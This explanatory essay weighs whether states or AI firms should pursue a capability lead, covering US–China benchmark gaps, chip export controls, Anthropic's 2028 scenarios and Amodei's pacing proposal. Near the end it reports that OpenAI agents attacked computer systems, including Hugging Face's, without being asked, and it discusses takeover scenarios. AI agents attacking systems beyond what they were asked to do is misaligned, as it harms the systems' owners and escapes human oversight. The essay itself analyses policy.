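# Should a State or Firm Try to Stay Ahead in AI? The Arguments and Their Historical Precedents

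## What a capability lead is, how it is measured and how large it is now

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and officials in both countries describe its development as a contest. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", as the non-profit 80,000 Hours notes in *China's AI runs on American chips*. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground" of global competition in September 2026, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. Whether a state or a firm should try to stay ahead depends first on what "ahead" means, and people use the word in several ways.

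A capability lead is the distance between one actor's best AI systems and a rival's, usually given as the number of months the rival needs to match them. It is a relative quantity. Absolute capability, meaning what a system can actually do, determines how useful or dangerous that system is, whoever else has one like it. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that country A scores 150 on some common scale and country B scores 144, and that each has been gaining one point a month. B now stands where A stood six months ago, so A has a six-month lead. A year later the position might look like this (the numbers are invented):

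| What happens in the year | A's gain per month | B's gain per month | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 1 | 162 | 156 | 6 points, 6 months |
| Both speed up, B by more | 1.5 | 2 | 168 | 168 | none |
| Both slow down equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 156 | 150 | 6 points, 12 months |
| Only A slows down | 0.5 | 1 | 156 | 156 | none |

When both speed up, A loses its lead even though it improves faster than ever before. When both slow down, A keeps its six points, and its lead in months doubles because B now takes two months to gain each point. Opponents of a slowdown have the last row in mind. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", AFP reported. Much of the argument over slowing down is about whether B's pace depends on A's.

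### Four things called a lead

Most people take a lead in AI to mean having more capable models, and the United States is ahead in this sense. It is also ahead in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. 80,000 Hours puts US compute at roughly 16 times China's total.

Domestic adoption, or how much a country's own firms and public services use AI, is harder to measure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care less about building human-level AI than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The Next Web (2026) reported that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. However, assembly-line robots don't necessarily use advanced AI.

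Distribution abroad gives another ranking. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the best American models are closed and customers pay to use them over the internet. According to Chan, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

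A company can hold one of these leads without another. Anthropic had the better model but lost business from Polsia, a San Francisco start-up that cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Polsia's founder told Bloomberg Businessweek that he would simply use Anthropic if cost were no problem (El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026)).

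Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks American debate suffers from mixing all this together. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives electricity as one example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, which commentators cite as a Chinese advantage in AI, but electricity can't train models without advanced chips, which China lacks. Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a problem for anyone who treats a lead as a condition for doing something else, because the condition can never be met unless someone puts a number on it.

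### Leads between firms and leads between states

The leading AI firm changes often. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its table of scores and release dates shows OpenAI in first place from April 2025, xAI from July, OpenAI from August, Google from November, OpenAI from December, Google from February 2026 and OpenAI from March. The six completed leads lasted 12, 4, 15, 3, 10 and 2 weeks, with a median of about seven weeks.

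That count is only approximate. When xAI took first place, its Grok 4 scored 0.16 points above OpenAI's o3, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. The count also uses release dates, so it leaves out stronger models that firms keep in-house. Still, this evidence suggests that a firm hoping to use its lead to slow down for safety would have weeks to do so.

Every firm in that sequence is American, so the United States kept its lead even as individual firms gained and lost theirs. A state leads as long as one of its firms does, so its lead can survive the failure of any single firm. A state trying to catch up does not depend on any one firm either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions (the frontier being the most capable systems of the day) against "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Holding back one Chinese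 company would leave the others still competing.

The United States has kept its lead, but Chinese models have matched the capabilities of American models some months later, by which time the American models had improved again. A lead like this can give people time to prepare defenses against a dangerous capability, but it can't keep China from ever acquiring it.

### The gap between the United States and China

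The gap in months is usually calculated by comparing dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines it as the time from when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score to when the trailing model was released. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index. The first American model in the table to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the lag in months does not measure this 7.8-point difference.

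Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures skill at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more ground, first in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) and then in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each on a leading Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that institute's newer results. The published lags run from three months to ten:

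| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five subject areas | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | 6 months (from release dates) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight with closed models, hacking | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
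| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese with US models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

Several of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones as a proxy for comparing China with the United States. The proxy is fair for now because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, but it would be misleading if a Chinese firm kept its best model closed.

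Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. In CAISI's method, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score, on a scale where every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times as high. Yet both models solved 96 per cent of the problems from one public mathematics contest, while on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

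Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so private tests deserve more weight. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek on hardware it controlled, and it committed to its set of tests before seeing results. However, CAISI is an agency of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison.

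The hacking results are precise but narrow. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, and it explicitly warns against inferring other capabilities from the scores.

Reports of a gap of a few per cent need more care than any of these. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, gives the American lead as 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and calls the gap "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, The Next Web reported. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating. But ratings of this kind, which come from chess, have no natural zero. Add 1,000 points to every model and the gap falls to 1.6 per cent without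 a single vote changing. What the 39 points do mean follows from the chess formula for the leader's expected share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters can be expected to prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This small edge reflects which answers people like, and that may have little to do with whether a model can complete a week of engineering work. Stanford HAI itself warns that Arena rankings may partly reflect how models have been adapted to the site.

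Other percentage estimates of the gap have shrunk further. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent.

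The apparent gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and the best American models depends on how it is measured. El Financiero wrote that K3 "practically matched" Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, for a fraction of the cost. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by the British and American institutes. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20. These tests were few and preliminary, but they were hard enough to reveal a lead. When Businessweek asked seven models to build a website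 for a coffee shop, most got every function right, so the task was too easy to rank them.

A reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026 is about six months, with a larger gap on some private tests and a smaller one on public tests. It is less clear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. AISI's figures show the gap in hacking skill narrowing from 2025 to mid-2026, while Epoch's general index shows the overall gap widening from three months to four, which could easily be noise. The newest forecast, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chip export controls and a crackdown on copying take hold.

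### Relative gains, the security dilemma and deterrence

The debate over whether such a gap is worth defending draws on the distinction between absolute and relative gains in international relations. Suppose an American firm sells chips to China, and the sale is worth two units to the United States and five to China. Both countries are better off, but a government that cares about relative gains will refuse the sale because its rival gains three units more than it does. How much sense this makes depends on whether the rival could use the extra three units against it.

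A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer makes another less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off. This can happen even if neither wants a fight, because neither can see the other's intentions and the same tools serve for defence and attack, as with an AI system that finds software flaws. Jonathan Czin of Brookings told AFP that Chinese officials have "a deeply ingrained suspicion" that American talk of restraint is a trap to slow China down. In the same AFP report, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", among firms and among countries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The security dilemma is a little more hopeful, since reassurance can sometimes resolve it.

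Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh its benefit. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Suppose one state has 1,000 warheads and another has 100, of which 50 would survive any surprise attack. If 50 warheads are enough to destroy the first state's cities, it cannot attack safely despite its tenfold advantage. Past that point, the number of warheads that survive matters more than the ratio, and strategists have long argued about whether a higher ratio still gives any advantage. Nobody knows whether there is an equivalent level of AI capability at which being second is good enough.

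People disagree about whether to seek a lead in AI, and why. Some want the largest lead they can get, because they expect AI to decide who holds power and do not trust a rival with it. Others want a lead so that the front-runner has time to slow down and work on safety without a less careful developer overtaking it. Critics of both views reply that seeking a lead is self-defeating, because rivals respond by hurrying, and the hurry is what makes the technology dangerous. Some scholars of how technologies spread think the contest over the best model is the wrong one to watch, because power has tended to go to the countries that used an invention most widely.

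## The case for holding the largest possible lead

People who want the largest possible lead in AI usually reason in four steps:

1. AI multiplies military, cyber and economic power, so the country with the best AI becomes stronger in most other ways too.
2. Early gains compound, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.
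3. A rival that gained a large advantage in this way would use it, in war or as a threat.
4. A country is therefore much safer with a margin over its rival than at parity, and a wide margin is safer than a narrow one.

A government can believe that its rival would use an advantage without thinking the rival especially wicked. Intentions are hard to read and leaders change, so a cautious government plans for what its rival could do. It also doesn't have to be sure that AI will decide who holds power. Chasing a big lead would waste money and goodwill if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, but a country that fell behind might get no second chance if AI proved decisive. Even a modest probability that AI will be decisive could justify the effort, provided that the effort doesn't itself make the world much more dangerous.

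The claim about compounding is what makes a few months seem so valuable. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind the other. If the power of their AI doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as strong as the follower. Now suppose that AI does more and more of the research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then six, then three and so on. The follower still stays exactly six months behind (the numbers are invented):

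| Month | Leader's power | Follower's power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The lead in months never changes, yet by the end the leader is almost nine times as strong as the follower. A country that expected a period like this would want every month of lead it could get. However, the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments never slow the leader down. On this schedule the leader's power would become infinite in month 24, so something has to slow its growth eventually, and nobody knows how soon.

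### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its limit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to take complete control of the world. In his analysis, whether the first developer of superhuman AI would gain one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far behind the next developer is. If the change takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several developers will probably go through it together. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible, and a two-year lead might be enough where a six-month lead would not.

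The leader needs more than a large gap. It must also stop its discoveries from leaking to rivals, turn intelligence into physical power quickly, and be willing to act before the gap closes. Against a nuclear-armed state, turning intelligence into physical power means finding a way to prevent retaliation. If any of these conditions fails, the leader can't dictate terms, though it may still be richer and better armed than its rival.

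There can be a case for a large lead even if it wouldn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect AI to produce a single winner want to be ahead when the contest ends, while those who expect the competition to go on indefinitely want a lasting advantage and so care more about protecting its sources, such as chips and skilled people. American officials have made both arguments.

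### How the largest possible lead became American policy

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the policy its best-known wording on 16 September 2022, in a speech published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Until then, he said, the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Such a policy lets a government sell older products to a rival whenever its own industry moves on to better ones, so the gap stays about the same. Sullivan rejected this for technologies that many others depend on, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

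His examples were advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, which hold data. He included AI among the computing technologies he called "force multipliers", but he didn't ask for the largest possible lead in AI itself. The speech is relevant to AI because developers can't train the best models without the best chips.

In an interview for Schneider and Zhang's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022), Wolf, a former US export-control official, explained how export controls had changed. Since the 1990s, governments had mostly controlled items with an identifiable use in weapons, such as components that could withstand radiation or worked at a frequency used in military radar. But modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines and software, which need experts to keep them running. The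 United States would therefore now restrict China's access to all of these, although most of their uses are commercial.

The Commerce Department published its rules on 7 October 2022, less than a month after the speech. The rules aimed to freeze China's production of advanced chips and its supercomputing, according to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Wolf found nothing in them to suggest a purely economic motive. But Sullivan had also praised controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries", and said that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. A Chinese official reading the speech could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to hold China back as well as protect itself.

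Sullivan applied the same thinking to AI two years later, in a speech to military officers published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He told them that "our lead is not guaranteed" and that America's rivals were unlikely to be bound by its principles. Some experts he had met expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with dramatic results within the decade, while others thought progress had stalled or soon would. He said the government had to be ready for all of these possibilities.

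Qian complains that nobody in Washington will say how long the lead should be. The best answer is probably that an official who doesn't know whether AI will improve slowly or explosively can't work that out, and may decide to take whatever lead is available. But this only makes sense while extending the lead requires little sacrifice, since at some point the sacrifice will outweigh the added safety.

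Sullivan did accept limits. He called his approach "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a short list of technologies. In ChinaTalk's interview *Jake Sullivan*, he said that officials considered how China might retaliate before they issued the 2022 rules, and kept the rules narrow to avoid a massive response. He said that response came later, when President Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

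Sullivan's essay *The Tech High Ground* (2026), in *Foreign Affairs*, is more cautious about what a lead can achieve. He writes that the contest with China "has no end date", and that pulling ahead would count as failure if it left Americans no more secure. He still defends a lead in computing power, and opposes relaxing the chip controls because he thinks that would give away one of the most decisive advantages that the United States and its allies have.

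The Trump administration stated the goal in stronger terms. In a foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that winning was "non-negotiable", according to a White House (2025) announcement. The administration gives a reason on the plan's website: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards".

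This is a different kind of lead from Sullivan's. An ecosystem grows when more people abroad build on American chips and models, so the administration wants to export them. One of the executive orders issued with the plan promotes these exports. Sullivan's 2022 policy depends on withholding the best chips from China. A government can do both by selling only to friendly countries, but each sale of chips abroad creates another route by which they might reach China.

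Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the US government's dealings with China on AI, became the government's most outspoken advocate of staying ahead in 2026. In May he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter, and even the large US defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Trump said much the same that month: whoever wins in AI wins (Mediafax, 2026, *Plan de siguranță între SUA și China pentru inteligența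 artificială*).

Bessent's claim is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, since a country whose entire armed forces had become irrelevant could not resist its rival's demands. But Bessent didn't explain how a lead in AI would defeat an army with nuclear weapons. He also had an audience at home to persuade. The Straits Times notes that his comments seemed to target Americans who object to data centres near their homes. His comments are good evidence of what the administration wants, but they do little to show that a lead would be decisive.

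The administration also rejected a pause. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He conceded that it had "some bad elements" but opposed "anything to control or stifle" it. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, and had suggested this change of name at the United Nations in September, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). His government agreed to talk to China about testing models and reporting serious incidents but did not promise to slow down, ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on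 AI race with China* (2026).

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Officials tend to assert that a lead is vital. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) makes the case in much more detail. The company has a financial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the chip controls and limits on copying that it recommends.

Anthropic's moral argument is that powerful AI may remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, inform on and arrest everyone else, which has restricted their control. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to China's sales of such technology to other autocrats.

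This is a good reason to fear AI in the hands of a dictatorship, but a weaker reason to think an American lead would prevent it. China built its surveillance system in Xinjiang with far less capable AI than it has today. Even in Anthropic's preferred future, China gets the equivalent of America's best 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. A lead would probably do more for people outside China, by making Chinese surveillance products less attractive to other governments and leaving Beijing less able to coerce its neighbours.

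Anthropic claims that a government can put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". If so, a lead of even six months could matter in a war, but it would matter little if armed forces need years to adopt a new system, as some specialists believe. Anthropic's evidence is that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. These purchases show that China wants to use AI in war, but not that it can do so within weeks.

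Software attacks are a better example, since new software needs no factories and little training. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. That month the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic suggests that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws to break into critical American infrastructure before anyone repaired them.

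The Firefox result is the most concrete evidence in the paper that going first has value, because the defenders used the time. They might still want more than six months, because a browser like Firefox can update itself on most people's computers within days, while a hospital or a power station may run old software for years.

Anthropic's argument that a lead in AI compounds rests on compute. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, which get more out of each chip. Once AI models do much of the research, more chips also mean more researchers. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. The estimate supports the claim that China will remain short of chips, but it doesn't show how quickly a shortage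 of chips becomes a gap between models. Chinese models have stayed about six months behind despite a much larger gap in compute. Anthropic attributes their ability to keep up to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and copying from American models.

If the United States stops these practices, Anthropic thinks, it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, or two to four times the present one. The paper then describes two versions of 2028:

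| | Large American lead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Washington tightens controls on chips and deters copying | Loopholes stay open and Washington relaxes some controls |
| Best models | The US is 12–24 months ahead and pulling away | China is a few months behind |
| Use abroad | American AI supports the world economy, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
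| Hacking | Democracies repair their systems and shut out Chinese hackers | Chinese hackers get into more infrastructure around the world |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them and have leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments help to shape them |

In the detailed version of Anthropic's bad scenario, American models remain slightly better than China's, much as they are now, although the introduction raises the possibility that China might overtake the United States. The harm comes from a rival that is close enough to make good use of its AI and that adopts it faster. This is why Anthropic wants a large lead rather than a narrow one. The scenario also weakens the claim that the best model brings the most power, because the country with the second-best models gains ground on the one with the best.

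The scenarios also can't show that the recommended policies would work, because Anthropic assumes that stricter controls produce a long lead and then describes the benefits. It separately argues that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety.

### How Beijing sees its own position

The four steps apply just as well from China's point of view. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which described AI as a new focus of international competition and called on China to build a first-mover advantage. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025 and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, used similar language, calling AI "the main battleground".

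Xi Jinping speaks differently to foreign audiences. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). At the APEC meeting where Trump rejected global rules, Xi asked the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi may well mean this, but a government that is behind has good reason to oppose dominance whether or not it would seek it for itself.

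Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason China was so committed to AI leadership, in remarks quoted by NDTV Profit. Gao was not speaking for the government, but his reasoning is almost the same as Bessent's with the countries swapped: the other side would misuse an advantage, so our side has to get ahead.

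China may be pursuing a different kind of lead, however. Sullivan believes Beijing wants to control things that other economies can't do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries, while making China independent of everyone else. In his view, Beijing doesn't think it has to be first in every advanced technology. If he is right, a longer American lead in AI models would leave much of China's leverage in place.

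### A lead for any state and a lead for democracies

The strategic argument applies equally to every state. An American and a Chinese official can each use it to explain why their own country should lead, but the two countries can't both succeed. It also gives people in Brazil or Indonesia no reason to care which one does.

The argument for democracies is meant to supply that reason. Voters, courts and a free press can restrain a democratic government's use of AI, but they have far less power over the Chinese Communist Party. Bessent told a congressional committee in September 2026, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" (report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Anthropic argues that the political system in which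 developers build the best AI will influence the rules for its use, and it wants elected governments to have that influence.

This argument works only if democracies actually hold the lead. In Anthropic's good scenario, every leading developer is American, so other democracies would depend on the United States to share the benefits. The coalition the United States is assembling also includes states that aren't democracies. Asianet Newsable reported that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, were among ten countries that signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 about protecting AI technology and its supply chains. They may be useful partners in a contest with China, but their membership fits a plan for American strength better than one for democratic rule.

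The lead also has to remain under democratic control at home. Sullivan pointed out in 2024 that private companies, not the government, were developing the most advanced AI. If AI lets a ruler do without human enforcers, as Anthropic fears, it could do so for an American president as well as a Chinese one.

These doubts grow with the size of the lead. A year's lead in finding software flaws would help the United States protect itself, and most other democracies would probably welcome it. A decisive strategic advantage would let the United States impose its will on France or India as easily as on China, and only its own institutions would restrain it. Someone could therefore support a lead of 12 to 24 months for democracies without wanting any country to have the largest possible lead.

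## The case for a lead as a means to safety

Many people want a lead in AI mainly because it gives them time. A developer that is well ahead can stop to test its system and work on alignment (making the system pursue the goals its developers intend) and still finish before a less careful rival. A developer level with its rival falls behind if it does the same.

Suppose that a rival will finish some dangerous kind of system in month 24 (the numbers are invented). Whether the leader still finishes first depends on the size of its lead and on how much extra safety work the system needs:

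| Extra safety work | Leader starts 12 months ahead | Leader starts 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finishes in month 12, a year before the rival | Finishes in month 21, three months before |
| 2 months | Month 14, ten months before | Month 23, one month before |
| 6 months | Month 18, six months before | Month 27, three months after |
| 12 months | Month 24, level with the rival | Month 33, nine months after |

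A leader that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on safety work and still be six months ahead. If its lead is only three months, it has to cut that work short, let its rival finish first, or persuade the rival to slow down too.

The leader could spread the delay out by working more slowly, but it wouldn't gain any more time. If it is six months ahead and drops to half its rival's speed, its lead lasts 12 months, in which it makes six months' worth of progress, so it gains six months. At three-quarters of the rival's speed, its lead lasts 24 months and it makes 18 months' worth of progress, again gaining six. The leader can gain more than that only if the rival also slows down or the leader can regain the lead it has lost.

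Safety work is most useful late in development, when developers can study models that resemble the dangerous ones. But if AI research compounds, a lead also gives its holder the most power during those months. The leader will then be most reluctant to give up part of its lead for safety work at the time when that work would help most.

### Careful firms at the frontier

Companies used this kind of argument before governments did. The argument is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who worry about it should be among those building it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effect on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough.

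In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

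Such a promise gives the front-runner more time without speeding up its work. If the second-placed firm is three months behind and the third is 12 months behind, the front-runner's lead grows from three months to 12 when the second firm drops out. However, the second firm must first decide that the front-runner is both careful and close to success, and it has strong commercial reasons to doubt both. OpenAI and Anthropic each say they put safety first, yet they announced new models within minutes of each other in September 2026, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker.

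Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and they justify their company slightly differently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible, to put pressure on competitors to copy them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that once a few have named a practice, those companies almost always take more interest in it.

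In this argument, a lead is useful for the influence it gives a company rather than for extra time, so it doesn't have to be long. Amodei writes that the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superhuman AI. Zvi believes that even the best company's precautions are inadequate. If so, getting every company to adopt them would not make up for the faster development.

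The argument from time is hard for a single firm to use, because a firm's lead usually lasts only weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Amodei has said Anthropic probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. But a firm that does this has little lead left for the next model.

### From firms to countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, that a country with a comfortable lead in AI could use part of that time for extra alignment work. A country in a close race, he argued, would have no margin for safety at all. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. Developers would have to keep control of the systems during that period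 of very rapid change.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about a neck-and-neck race in its paper on 2028. The claim is plausible for safety work that takes months, since in the table a leader that starts three months ahead loses its place if it spends six months on such work. It is less plausible for precautions that take days.

A wide gap between countries doesn't remove the pressure between companies. If every Chinese developer were two years behind, OpenAI would still have Google and Anthropic close behind it. The United States could therefore have plenty of time to slow down while none of its companies felt able to do so. To turn a national lead into safety, somebody has to get the leading American companies to slow down together.

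### Amodei's plan for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international coordination to "pace" AI research done by AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies keep training new models but improve them slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up.

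Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that the beginnings of recursive self-improvement had made AI progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

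Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were so limited then that studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Developers would use the time to work on better testing, more reliable operations, alignment, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

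The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

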